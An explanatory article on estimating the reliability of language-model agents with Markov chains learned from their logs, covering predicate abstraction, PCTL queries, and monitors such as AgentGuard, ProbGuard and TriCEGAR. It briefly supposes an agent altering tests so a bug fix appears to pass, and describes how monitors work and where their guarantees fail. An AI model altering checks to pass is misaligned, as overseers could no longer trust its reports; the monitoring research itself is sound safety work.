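# Checking the reliability of language-model agents with Markov models learned from their logs

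## What is being checked, and the concepts needed

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing and calling tools one after another, for example to read a file, query a database, run a program or move a robot arm. Most agents log what they do. Since 2025 a few research groups have used these logs to calculate how reliable an agent is. They use probabilistic model checking, a technique that computer scientists developed for communication protocols and other systems whose behaviour involves chance. The procedure reduces each moment in a log to a few yes-or-no facts, counts how often one combination of facts follows another, and turns the counts into a small mathematical model. A program then computes the probability that the model ends in success, ends in failure or passes through a forbidden event.

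*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a financial company that ships an agent to handle refunds after measuring that it solves 72 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark at the first attempt. The company then needs to know how reliable the agent would be with a larger budget of steps, and whether a fallback search tool would help. It cannot work out either from the 72 per cent, which is one average over whole runs. Nor can it use that average to judge a run in progress. An agent that has already failed three times to find the customer's order no longer has a 72 per cent chance of succeeding, and the team may want to step in.

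### From a log to a Markov chain

Take an agent that fixes bugs in code. It receives a bug report and a test that reproduces the bug, and it can search the code, edit a file, run the tests, submit a patch or give up. One attempt at one bug is a run. The trace of a run is the recorded sequence of situations and tool calls in it:

$$\sigma_0 \xrightarrow{a_0} \sigma_1 \xrightarrow{a_1} \cdots \rightarrow \sigma_n$$

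Each $\sigma$ is a detailed snapshot (the files, the test output, the conversation so far) and each $a$ is a tool call.

Two snapshots in a log are almost never identical, so counting how often each one occurs is not useful. Predicate abstraction solves this by replacing each snapshot $\sigma$ with the truth values of a fixed list of predicates, $(\varphi_1(\sigma), \ldots, \varphi_n(\sigma))$. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the agent or its environment at one moment. Each combination of truth values is an abstract state, which stands for all the snapshots that share it. With $n$ predicates there are at most $2^n$ abstract states, and usually fewer, since some combinations cannot occur. Two useful predicates for the code-fixing agent are "the agent has edited a file" and "the tests passed on the current version of the code". The tests cannot all pass before the first edit, because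 one of them reproduces the bug, so only three of the four combinations can occur.

The list of predicates also determines which properties the team can check with the model. For example, if the team forbids the agent to alter the tests, it needs a predicate for whether the tests have been altered. Without one, a genuine fix and a test suite altered to pass are assigned to the same abstract state.

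A Markov chain (discrete-time Markov chain, or DTMC) is a finite set of states with, for each state, fixed probabilities of which state comes next. Here is one for the code-fixing agent, where each step is one tool call and the probabilities are invented.

| State | Agent has edited a file | Tests passed | Next state and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | no | Start 0.5, Edited 0.4, Failure 0.1 |
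| Edited | yes | no | Edited 0.5, Passing 0.4, Failure 0.1 |
| Passing | yes | yes | Success 0.75, Edited 0.25 |
| Success | run over | run over | Success 1 |
| Failure | run over | run over | Failure 1 |

Success means that the agent submits its patch while the tests pass, and Failure means that it gives up or runs out of steps. Both are absorbing states, which the chain never leaves, so each leads back to itself with probability 1. The move from Passing back to Edited represents the agent making another change after the tests already pass. The probability of eventually reaching Success is 0.60 from Start, 0.75 from Edited and about 0.94 from Passing.

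All of this assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and not on how the agent reached it. In the table, an agent in Edited has a 0.4 chance of reaching Passing at its next step whether the tests have failed once or nineteen times. This is a strong assumption for a language-model agent, because the model usually receives the history of the run as part of its input, and nineteen failures in that history may well change what it does next.

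A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with choices. In each state the agent picks an action, which fixes the probabilities of the next state. In Edited, for example, the agent can run the tests, edit again or give up, and if it runs the tests they pass with probability 0.5. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and once it is fixed the MDP becomes a Markov chain. An agent that runs the tests on 80 per cent of its visits to Edited, edits on 10 per cent and gives up on 10 per cent produces exactly the Edited row of the table. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, define a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state. An analyst can use an MDP to find the highest or lowest probability of success over all policies, but this doesn't show what this particular agent tends to do.

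### Properties and model checkers

Analysts usually write their questions in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The query `P=? [ F success ]` gives the probability of eventually reaching Success. Replacing `=?` with a limit produces a statement that is true or false of each state. For example, `P>=0.9 [ F success ]` holds in the table only for Passing and Success. For things that must never happen, analysts use the operator G, which means "always". `P=? [ G !tests_altered ]` gives the probability that the agent never alters the tests, provided that `tests_altered` is on the list of predicates.

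PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers, programs that take a Markov model and a property and compute the probability that the model satisfies the property. They compute it by solving equations over the model's states rather than by simulating many runs.

In *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska and Parker call the resulting answers numerically exact, but they are exact only for the model. Suppose the agent's true chance of moving from Edited to Passing were 0.3 instead of the table's 0.4, and its chance of staying in Edited were 0.1 higher. The agent would then succeed from Start with probability 0.55, but PRISM would still return 0.60 because it uses the probabilities in the table.

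### The method before language models

Engineers treated software as a Markov chain well before these tools existed. *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (Cheung, 1980) starts from the observation that a program with known errors can still serve its users well if they rarely need the defective parts. Its model combines the reliability of each module with the measured probabilities of passing from one module to another. Those probabilities depend on how a particular group of users exercises the program, so the same code can be reliable for one group and unreliable for another. The work on agents also uses measured transitions, but it has no ready-made list of modules to serve as states.

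According to Kwiatkowska and Parker, the first algorithms for probabilistic model checking date from the 1980s and dealt mostly with properties that hold with probability 0 or 1. Hansson and Jonsson's PCTL, from 1994, let engineers put a probability and a time limit into one requirement, such as that a service follows a request within two seconds with at least 98 per cent probability. Model checkers fit for industrial use arrived only in the 2000s.

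Those checkers needed a finite model, but real programs have counters and queues without a fixed limit. *Probabilistic Model Checking Modulo Theories*, by Wachter, Zhang and Hermanns, addresses this with PASS, a tool that applies predicate abstraction to the text of a probabilistic program. Its first example is a loop that counts up to N, where N can be any whole number above 2. At each step the counter advances with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it stays where it is, except at N−1, where the program enters a bad state instead. PASS uses three predicates: the counter is below N−1, the counter equals N−1, and the state is bad. For each instruction, it uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution, to find every move between abstract states that some concrete state could make. It adds all these moves to the abstract model. The resulting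 model has four reachable states, and the highest probability of ending up in the bad one is 0.1 for every N above 2.

The abstract model contains a counterpart for everything the program can do, so the probability of harm computed from it is never below the true one. Wachter and colleagues prove this for properties that put an upper limit on the probability of something bad. The computed bound therefore cannot make an unsafe program look safe, but it can be too loose to be useful. For a file-transfer protocol whose file size they left open, PASS could show only that the sender fails to report a successful transmission with probability at most 1. When they fixed the size at 16 chunks and allowed at least two retransmissions, the bound fell to 0.000423, which was the exact value for two retransmissions.

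### An abstraction estimated from logs

Nobody can do the same for a tool-using agent, because there is no program text from which to derive the abstraction. The code around the language model is ordinary software, but a large neural network chooses the next tool in response to a long document, and the result of the call depends on an external environment, such as a codebase, a website or a kitchen. The abstraction therefore has to be estimated by observing the agent.

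Four systems from 2025 and 2026 do this. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds an MDP of an agent while it works and checks the model repeatedly with Storm. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) learns a Markov chain from earlier runs and uses it to warn of safety violations before they happen. It was first presented in August 2025 as Pro2Guard and revised in 2026. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns predicates from the logs so that the developer doesn't have to choose them. TraceToChain, the software behind *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, fits a chain with absorbing success and failure states to stored traces and tests whether the fit is good enough to rely on. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing agent safety. They judge monitoring during a run to be the most mature way of enforcing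 safety, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

Losing the program text matters most where one abstract state covers situations that behave differently, as nearly every abstract state does. In the loop example, "the counter is below N−1" covers both a counter about to reach N−1 and counters still far off. PASS keeps both behaviours as alternatives and computes its bound from the worse one, whereas a chain learned from counts averages them. The 0.75 chance of success from Edited could come from a log in which half the visits had the right file open and a 0.95 chance of success, while the other half were rewriting the wrong module and had a 0.55 chance. The average describes that log well enough, but it is not an upper or lower limit for any single run, and it changes when the mixture of bugs changes.

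A log also contains only what occurred during recording. Koohestani concedes that runtime verification, which checks a system against its actual executions, cannot prove anything about paths that nobody has observed. In classical abstraction refinement, a counterexample is spurious when the real system cannot produce it. In TriCEGAR, Koohestani and colleagues have no such system to check against, so they treat a sequence of abstract states as spurious when no trace in the log supports it. They state that they guarantee nothing about unobserved executions.

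Collecting enough runs fixes part of this problem by bringing the estimated probabilities close to the true ones. ProbGuard includes a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, which gives a number of samples that keeps an estimate within a stated error with a stated confidence. But Wang and Wei state that their bound covers estimation error and not an inadequate abstraction. More runs would estimate the 0.75 more precisely, but the model would still combine the two kinds of visit to Edited. They also name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results, which is a fair concern because they define an agent as choosing actions based on the interaction history.

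Stronger claims about language models are possible when their probabilities can be read directly instead of estimated. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) writes a model's text generation as a Markov chain in PRISM's language. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) prunes unlikely branches from such a chain and has a proved upper bound, which it tightens by restoring the pruned branches that carry the most probability. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) studies the case closest to an agent, in which a language model picks actions in an MDP. Storm gives exact safety guarantees for this case, but only if the model sees a description of the current state and keeps no memory of earlier ones. An agent that keeps its history and acts on a live codebase meets neither condition.

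### Stored logs and runs in progress

An analyst can use the learned model after runs have finished, or a monitor can use the same model during a run. TraceToChain is meant for the analyst. From one set of traces, the company with the refund agent could compute the probability of success within 10 or 50 steps. It could also change the probabilities in one row of the transition matrix to represent a fallback tool, then recompute. Neither requires running the benchmark again. The results describe runs in general and don't need to be computed quickly.

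During a run, a monitor evaluates the predicates at the current moment, finds the matching abstract state and obtains the probability of staying safe from there. It intervenes if this probability is below a user-set safety threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. AgentGuard keeps updating its model as new tool calls arrive, while ProbGuard learns its model beforehand and leaves it unchanged during the run. In one of Wang and Wei's examples, a household agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The chain puts its probability of staying safe at 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule and the risky move. ProbGuard does not block the action, so turning off the stove still depends on the language model's response.

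## Recording runs and choosing the states

An abstract state can contain only facts recorded in the log, so the choice of states starts with the logging code. In TriCEGAR, Koohestani and colleagues hook a logger into the agent framework. At every tool call, it stores the tool's name, the arguments, the result and a snapshot of selected variables. The snapshot has three parts. Goal variables describe the task and stay the same throughout the run. Checkpoint variables are flags that mark progress, such as whether the tests have passed. State variables are counts and other measurements that change as the agent works. Here is a possible record for the code-fixing agent, with invented values:

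| Part of the record | Content after one call |
|---|---|
| Tool | run_tests |
| Arguments | the test file for bug 4127 |
| Result | 1 test failed, 212 passed |
| Goal variables | bug number: 4127 |
| Checkpoint variables | edited: yes; tests passed: no; committed: no |
| State variables | calls so far: 14; failed test runs: 3; lines changed: 22 |

An analyst can use the checkpoint variables to define which snapshots count as success or failure, the state variables to build other predicates, and the goal variables to sort runs by task. In the TriCEGAR prototype, a developer still chooses which variables to capture before the automatic part begins. If the log also keeps the full result of each call, an analyst can often reconstruct a variable that the developer forgot. Missing detail is a practical obstacle. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves the raw runs of SWE-bench and τ-bench, two well-known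 agent benchmarks, to future work because TraceToChain would need feature data for each of their steps.

The log also has to show how each run ended, since a run that crashed halfway reached neither success nor failure. The developer has to decide what counts as one step. Wang and Wei record one abstract state per agent step for household agents. For the self-driving system Apollo, they record one per control cycle, which lasts a tenth of a second, and the car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9 per cent of cycles. Recording one state per tool call avoids this repetition, but a call can last a second or an hour, so the log needs timestamps if any rule involves time.

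### States written by hand

In AgentGuard, the developer lists the states, actions and properties in a configuration file, and the agent's code calls the function `log_transition` each time the agent uses a tool. Koohestani demonstrates this on RepairAgent, an existing bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. RepairAgent's control program already moves through stages, so AgentGuard can use them as its states: "Understand the bug", "Collect information", "Try to fix the bug", and the final states "Fix_Success" and "Fix_Failed".

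States like these take little work to define, and anyone on the team can read them. But a stage describes what the agent is trying to do and leaves out how well it is going. "Try to fix the bug" covers both a first patch and a tenth. Koohestani allows a state to include more, such as whether the agent has written tests, whether they passed, or what is in its memory. Somebody then has to write the rules that turn log entries into such states and revise them when the tools change. Koohestani names this manual work as a limitation of AgentGuard, and it was the reason for building TriCEGAR.

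ProbGuard's developer starts from the safety rule instead. One of Wang and Wei's rules for a household agent forbids it to stay out of the kitchen for a time T or longer while the stove is on:

`G !(stove_on & !agent_in_kitchen & elapsed>=T)`

ProbGuard uses only the rule's three predicates, which give eight combinations of truth values. The developer removes combinations that cannot occur. For instance, if the timer restarts whenever the agent returns, the agent cannot be in the kitchen and also have been away for T, which rules out two of the eight. A function called `valid_tran` then excludes impossible moves between the remaining states, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision in the driving model. ProbGuard's Laplace smoothing gives a small probability to moves that never occurred in the log, and `valid_tran` prevents it from doing this for impossible moves. The code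 that adapts ProbGuard to a domain came to about 200 lines of Python for household agents and 250 for driving.

Predicates taken from the rule are always enough to express it, but they may be poor at predicting when the agent will break it. In Wang and Wei's story, the agent leaves the stove because it receives a second request, such as fetching a package from the porch. None of the three predicates records whether a request is waiting. The state "stove on, agent in the kitchen" therefore covers evenings with and without a waiting request, and the chain assigns both the same probability of staying safe.

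### States learned from the log

TriCEGAR generates candidate predicates from the types of the logged variables. It compares numbers with thresholds between observed values, such as "more than 10 calls so far". It tests whether a flag is true, and it tests whether a collection is empty or how large it is. Predicates about the meaning of a text were still in development when Koohestani and colleagues described the prototype.

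A decision tree then selects among the candidates. All snapshots start in one group, $D$. For each candidate predicate $\pi$, the algorithm splits $D$ into the snapshots where $\pi$ is true and those where it is false, and computes how much the split reduces uncertainty about the agent's next tool. This reduction is the information gain:

$$\mathrm{IG}(D,\pi)=H(A\mid D)-\sum_{b\in\{\text{true},\,\text{false}\}}\frac{|D_b|}{|D|}\,H(A\mid D_b)$$

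Here $A$ is the next tool and $H=-\sum_a p_a\log_2 p_a$ is the Shannon entropy of its distribution, in bits. Entropy is zero when the next tool is certain and grows as the probabilities become more even. Suppose the code-fixing agent's log has 200 snapshots and the candidate predicate is "the agent has edited a file".

| Next tool | All snapshots | Not edited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 100 | 75 | 25 |
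| Edit | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Run tests | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.50 | 0.81 | 1.50 |

Each branch holds half the snapshots, so the gain is $1.50-(0.5\times0.81+0.5\times1.50)$, or about 0.34 bits. All of the gain comes from the unedited branch, where the agent never runs the tests. The algorithm keeps the predicate with the highest gain, repeats the search inside each branch, and stops when no candidate's gain exceeds a set threshold. Each leaf of the finished tree is an abstract state.

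The CEGAR in TriCEGAR stands for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. In the full design, whenever the model checker returns a counterexample that no trace in the log supports, the algorithm splits the responsible leaf and checks again. Koohestani and colleagues had not yet implemented this loop as of January 2026. Their prototype periodically rebuilds the model with newer traces, but it chooses the states by information gain alone.

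*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for the first half of the job. Its traces come from a penetration-testing agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. For each machine, the language model reads the runs, proposes categories for the agent's commands and the machine's replies, and merges categories that mean the same thing. It then gives each step of every run two labels, one for the command and one for the reply. For example, a reply showing that the user may run any command as administrator gets a label such as EXPLOITABLE_SUDO.

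Alergia, an older algorithm for learning automata, turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain. It builds a tree with one node for each distinct beginning of a run, then merges nodes from which the runs continue with similar frequencies. Two nodes with the same label can therefore remain separate states. For example, a failed test after the code-fixing agent's first edit would have the same label as one after its tenth. If the agent usually edits again after the first and goes back to searching after the tenth, Alergia can keep them apart, given enough runs. A developer using predicates would have to think of counting the edits to make the same distinction.

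The language model labels each step with the whole run in its input, so the label of the third step may reflect what happened at the fifteenth. That does little harm when the aim is to explain finished runs, which is one of the two uses that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried. But a monitor that makes predictions during a run has to label each step before the later steps happen, and might label it differently.

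TraceToChain groups similar steps. It represents each step as a list of numbers, taken either from simple features (the type of tool, whether the call was a retry, the error code) or from a neural encoding of the agent's written reasoning. It then applies Ward clustering, which starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union least increases the spread within groups. It chooses the number of groups using the silhouette score, which is high when steps lie closer to their own group than to the next nearest one. The groups are then named after their most common features. For a ReAct-style agent, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, the names were "plan", "tool_call", "retry", "reflect", "error_parse" and "wait".

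These names do not work as predicates, although they look like them. An analyst can use such a chain to answer questions about success, failure and the number of steps, but not about altered tests, because no group represents them. Steps that resemble each other may also lead to different outcomes, because neither the clustering nor the silhouette score takes the outcome of the run into account. In the ReAct example, which used generated traces, the estimated probability of succeeding at the next step ranged from 0.034 for "retry" to 0.082 for "error_parse", and the 95 per cent intervals of all six groups overlapped. If TraceToChain's tests of fit reject the chain, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the traces into more uniform sets or choosing new features.

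### Few states or many

With few predicates, a state merges situations that have different futures. Koohestani and colleagues had this problem with a simple agent that reads and writes files. They built a model from 1,000 ordinary runs and tested it on 1,000 runs with planted anomalies, such as an unusual ratio of reads to writes. The model detected the anomalies but also raised many false alarms about the ratio. They attribute the false alarms to abstract states that cover too many different situations.

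Too many predicates leave too few observations of each state, since ten predicates allow up to 1,024 states. In Wang and Wei's stove model, the log contains 184 moves out of the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen", and the agent turned the stove on in 31 of them. Three more predicates that divided this state evenly would produce eight states with 23 moves each. The agent would turn the stove on in about four of the 23, and one more or one fewer would change the estimated probability of turning it on by over four percentage points.

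In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) show how badly a model can predict when it has too many states for its data. They define a state as the kind of message or tool call that came last, which gives between 7 and 43 states on twelve public datasets. They compared this with RPNI, an algorithm that merges very few states unless it also receives examples of impossible runs. The largest contrast in their prediction tests is on 2,000 runs of the bug-fixing agent SWE-agent, where their method found 25 states and RPNI found 59,510. They trained on 1,600 of the runs, which average 87 steps, so each of the 25 states had over 5,000 steps on average and each of RPNI's had between two and three. They scored each model's predictions of the next step by cross-entropy, where lower is better. The 25-state model scored 1.07 bits and RPNI scored 4.28, which is worse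 than the 2.85 bits they got by ignoring the state and using only the overall frequency of each step.

RPNI is an extreme case, and it ran out of time before it finished merging. Alergia, a more serious competitor, found 35 states on the same dataset, but features computed from its states predicted failure less well on eight of nine datasets. Cho and colleagues attribute this to lower counts. ATLAS has far less data to divide among its states. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues made 20 runs per machine with at most 20 turns each, so no machine's log has more than 400 steps. For two of the machines, Alergia produced chains of 57 and 41 states, which leaves at most about seven and ten steps per state on average. Chains like these may show what the agent tends to do, but I would not trust their individual probabilities.

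A decision tree makes this problem easier to manage because each split replaces only one state with two, so ten splits give 11 states. In ProbGuard, a new predicate can double the number of states. Computing time is a much smaller concern at these sizes. Using stored results, ProbGuard's check took 13 milliseconds for 8 states, 28 for 16 and less than 50 for 32.

### Putting history into a state

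A state can contain facts about the past without breaking the Markov property. The stove rule requires such a fact, because the room looks the same whether the agent left one minute ago or twenty. The logger keeps a timer, and the predicate `elapsed>=T` reduces it to yes or no. With T set at ten minutes, "stove on, agent away, limit not reached" is one state, and "stove on, agent away, limit reached" is another, which violates the rule.

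With only one threshold, the chain has very little memory. Agents that have been away for one minute and for nine minutes are in the same state, so the chain assigns them the same chance of breaking the rule at the next step. A second predicate, `elapsed>=T/2`, would separate them but add more states.

For traffic rules with deadlines, Wang and Wei use an exact countdown. One rule requires the car to start moving within 100 control cycles (ten seconds) of the light turning green if nothing is in the way. A small automaton starts counting when the light turns green, stops if the car moves, and enters a violation state if the count runs out. It has 103 states: one for idle, 101 for the values from 100 down to 0, and one for the violation. ProbGuard combines these states with those of the learned chain. This multiplies the number of states but doesn't reduce the data available for estimating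 each probability, because the countdown follows a fixed rule and the other probabilities still come from the original chain. The method therefore assumes that the car is no more likely to move after waiting nine seconds than after waiting one.

For the code-fixing agent, the predicate "the tests have failed more than five times" would separate a run with one failure from a run with nineteen. TriCEGAR can find this kind of predicate by itself if the log includes the counter. But once the tree has split on a variable, it does not use that variable again on the same branch. So after separating out the runs with more than five failures, it could not divide them again at fifteen.

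Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, have a more general way to carry history forward. They write the state as the output of a short program:

$$s_t=\phi(s_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1})$$

At each step the program $\phi$ takes the previous state, the new observation and the last action, updates counters, flags and notes, and discards the rest. Chittepu and colleagues searched for such programs with a genetic algorithm in which a language model proposes the changes. To shorten the agent's input, they gave it this state in place of its full history. On text-based household and science tasks, the agent's success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the state than with the full history, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.8 to +5.3. The input shrank by up to 71 per cent on the household tasks and 57 per cent on the science tasks. So an agent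 can do without much of its history on tasks of this sort, but the state it used here was still a written record, much richer than a handful of yes-or-no predicates.

### Why the next tool is a poor guide to success

TriCEGAR splits states by information gain on the agent's next tool, which every log contains, whereas outcomes need a judge or a test. Li, Walsh and Littman classified state abstractions in 2006 by what they preserve. As Chittepu and colleagues summarise the classification, an abstraction can preserve the dynamics and rewards, only the value of each action, or only the action that a policy selects, in order from the strongest requirement to the weakest. Koohestani and colleagues class TriCEGAR with the abstractions that preserve the dynamics, but its criterion favours splits that help predict the agent's choice, which is the weakest requirement. It may therefore fail to separate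 two situations that call for the same action, even when one is a step from success and the other is hopeless.

Suppose the log has 200 snapshots taken just after an edit. In 100 of them the agent has edited the file that contains the bug, and in the other 100 it has edited the wrong file. The agent has no information that distinguishes the two cases, so in each group it runs the tests next 80 times and edits again 20 times. The predicate "the edited file contains the bug" then has an information gain of zero, and the algorithm will never split on it. Now suppose that 90 snapshots from the first group and 30 from the second belong to runs that eventually succeed. If the algorithm chose splits that predict the outcome instead of the next action, the same predicate would gain 0.30 bits.

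In real logs of bug-fixing agents, what follows a given state is almost the same in successful and failed runs. Cho and colleagues measured this difference for each state in the SWE-agent data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.001, compared with 0.014 for an airline customer-service benchmark and 0.136 for OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer.

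They also tried grouping the steps by their connection with the outcome, and measured the benefit by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Regrouping raised the AUROC by 0.044 on average over eight datasets. It rose by 0.143 on ATBench, a set of runs labelled safe or unsafe, but stayed at 0.66 on SWE-agent. A different classifier that also used error rates and message lengths within each state reached 0.80 on SWE-agent. For this kind of agent, a log of tool names leaves out much of what distinguishes a run that is going well, so the predicates need to use the results of the calls.

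Koohestani and colleagues mention in their appendix that the tree could instead classify each snapshot by whether the run later violated the property. This would suit a reliability model better, but it needs many more runs. All the snapshots in a run share one outcome, so 200 snapshots from ten runs contain 200 choices of tool but only ten outcomes.

### Four states for the code-fixing agent

We can now give the code-fixing agent a simpler set of states, small enough to calculate with by hand. In this version the agent cannot give up, so it works until it commits a patch that passes the tests or reaches its limit on tool calls. The definitions of success and failure follow the examples that Koohestani and colleagues give for TriCEGAR.

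| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The agent has not edited anything yet |
| B | The agent has edited a file but has not yet committed with passing tests |
| Success | The agent has committed and the tests passed on the committed version |
| Failure | The agent has spent its budget without reaching Success |

Some details must be settled before counting transitions. Success takes priority over Failure, so a passing commit on the last permitted call counts as a success. "Has edited" means the agent has made at least one edit, so an agent that undoes its only edit stays in B, and no run ever returns to A. Every further edit resets the "tests passed" flag, and a commit with failing tests leaves the agent in B.

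B deliberately merges the Edited and Passing states of the earlier five-state chain, where the probability of success was 0.75 from Edited and about 0.94 from Passing. If an analyst merged the two using runs that followed that chain, the probability from B would be 0.75, since every run enters it through Edited, and the probability from the start would remain 0.60. However, a monitor would keep reporting 0.75 after the tests had passed, instead of 0.94. Predictions over a few steps would also be wrong. After its first edit the agent needs at least two more calls, one to run the tests and one to commit, but the merged chain would give it a 0.21 chance of success on the first of these calls.

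The four states also leave out the number of calls so far. A real budget runs out at one particular call, but this chain can represent it only as a fixed chance of failure at every call from A and from B.

Take a run in which the agent searches twice, edits a file, runs the tests and sees them fail, edits again, runs the tests and sees them pass, and commits. Its seven calls become seven transitions between eight entries:

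A → A → A → B → B → B → B → Success

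## Estimating the probabilities, and how many runs that takes

The seven-call trace above contains two transitions from A to A, one from A to B, three from B to B and one from B to Success. To estimate the chain, an analyst adds up these transitions over all runs. Suppose the log holds 100 complete runs of the code-fixing agent, all starting in A, with these invented totals:

| From | To A | To B | To Success | To Failure | All departures |
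|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 250 |
| B | 0 | 210 | 60 | 30 | 300 |

Each estimated probability is a count divided by the total of its row:

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of transitions from state $i$ to state $j$, and $n_i$ is the number of transitions that start in $i$, including each call where the agent stays in $i$. From A, the agent stays with probability 0.60, moves to B with 0.36 and fails with 0.04. From B, it stays with probability 0.70, succeeds with 0.20 and fails with 0.10.

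Two equations then give the probability of eventual success. Write $h_A$ and $h_B$ for that probability from each state. An agent in B either succeeds at the next call or is still in B and faces the same odds again, so

$$h_B=0.2+0.7\,h_B,\qquad h_B=\frac{0.2}{0.3}=\frac{2}{3}$$

From A it has to reach B first:

$$h_A=0.6\,h_A+0.36\,h_B,\qquad h_A=\frac{0.36}{0.4}\times\frac{2}{3}=0.6$$

But 60 of the 100 runs ended in success, so the analyst could have found the 0.6 by counting them.

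### Why the chain returns the raw success rate

The two figures agree for any log in which the runs are complete and all start in the same state, provided the analyst uses the plain counts. The proof compares how often the runs visited each state with how often the fitted chain would visit it.

Let $R$ be the number of runs. In a complete run, every visit to a state other than Success or Failure ends with a departure, so $n_j$ is also the number of visits to state $j$. Each visit begins in one of two ways. Either the run starts in $j$, or a transition leads there:

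$$n_j=R\cdot[\,j=\text{start}\,]+\sum_i n_{ij}$$

The bracket equals 1 for the start state and 0 for the others. Now divide by $R$, write $v_j=n_j/R$ for the average number of visits per run, and replace $n_{ij}$ by $n_i\hat p_{ij}$:

$$v_j=[\,j=\text{start}\,]+\sum_i v_i\,\hat p_{ij}$$

The expected numbers of visits in the fitted chain satisfy exactly these equations, since the chain also visits a state either by starting there or by moving there. The equations have only one solution, because every state in the log belongs to a run that ended, and so the fitted chain ends with probability 1 too. The observed averages are therefore the chain's expected visits. The chain enters Success at most once, so its probability of success is the expected number of moves into Success:

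$$\sum_i v_i\,\hat p_{i,\text{Success}}=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{R}\cdot\frac{n_{i,\text{Success}}}{n_i}=\frac{\text{number of successful runs}}{R}$$

In the example, the average run visits A 2.5 times and B 3 times, and $3\times0.2=0.6$.

The proof doesn't use the Markov property, so it holds even for an agent whose every choice depends on the whole history of the run. The average length of a run, 5.5 calls in the example, also has to match. The financial company with the refund agent would get back the same 72 per cent it started with. A fitted chain that reproduces the overall success rate or mean length of the runs it was fitted to is therefore no evidence that the chain describes the agent.

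*Measuring the Unmeasurable* calculates the probability of eventual success from the same expected visits. It puts the probabilities of moving between unfinished states in a matrix $Q$ and computes $N=(I-Q)^{-1}$, whose entries are the expected numbers of visits. TraceToChain smooths its counts, so its estimate differs slightly from the raw rate.

A chain can add to the raw fractions by estimating success from later states, success within a step limit, and the effects of hypothetical changes to the agent. In this small example, even the estimate for B is just the raw fraction, 60 successes in the 90 runs that reached B, because no run returns to A. When agents can return to earlier states, the chain's estimate may differ from the raw fraction.

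Suppose that 100 runs of the earlier five-state chain start in Edited, and that 80 get the tests to pass, which moves them to Passing, while 20 fail. Of the 80 that pass, 60 succeed without another edit and 20 make another edit, which returns them to Edited. Only 5 of those 20 get the tests to pass again and succeed, and the other 15 fail. Repeated calls within the same state do not affect the result. In total, 65 of the 80 runs that reached Passing at least once succeeded, a proportion of 0.81.

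The chain gives 0.92. It pools all 120 stays in Edited, 85 of which led to Passing, so it gives an agent that has just changed working code a 71 per cent chance of getting the tests to pass again. In the log, that chance was 25 per cent. From the start, however, the chain gives 0.65, exactly the raw success rate. If the agent had the Markov property, pooling would help, because each estimate would use more data. Analysts can test for the property, but not by checking whether the chain matches the overall success rate.

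An analyst can often handle step limits by counting, too. If the logged runs lasted up to 50 calls, the analyst can compute the fraction that succeeded within 20 directly from the log. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses this fraction as the baseline for judging the chain. The chain is needed for limits that the log does not cover and for changes such as a fallback tool that alters one row of the matrix, but its answers in these cases are extrapolations. When the expected visits in $N$ are large, a small change in one row can have a large effect on the result. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends using the calculation to choose which changes to test in a new benchmark run.

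### Moves that never occurred

With plain counts, a move that never occurred gets probability zero. If none of the 100 runs had failed from B, the fitted chain would have given an agent in B a 100 per cent chance of success. Laplace smoothing avoids this by adding a constant $\alpha$ to every count. Wang and colleagues apply it in ProbGuard only to the moves that the developer's function `valid_tran` allows:

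$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}+\alpha}{n_i+k_i\,\alpha}\ \text{ if the move is valid, and 0 otherwise}$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of valid moves from state $i$. ProbGuard and TraceToChain set $\alpha=1$, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation of each move.

Each of the two unfinished states in the code-fixing chain has three valid moves. From A the agent can stay, move to B or fail, and from B it can stay, succeed or fail. With 100 runs, smoothing changes the probability of success from A only from 0.600 to 0.592. Now suppose that the log contains a tenth of the data, in the same proportions:

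| | Plain counts | After adding 1 | Success probability after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 15 stay, 9 to B, 1 fails | 16, 10, 2 | 10/12 × 7/11 = 0.53 |
| From B | 21 stay, 6 succeed, 3 fail | 22, 7, 4 | 7/11 = 0.64 |

Six of the ten runs succeeded, but the smoothed chain gives a success probability of 0.53. The imaginary observations affect the rarest moves most, and the rarest move here is failure from A, whose count doubles from 1 to 2.

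TraceToChain adds 1 to the count of moves to every state and to both outcomes, whether or not the move is possible. On the same ten runs this gives 0.56. This is nearer to 0.6 only because the smoothed chain gives the agent a 1 in 29 chance of going directly from A to Success without editing anything, which is impossible.

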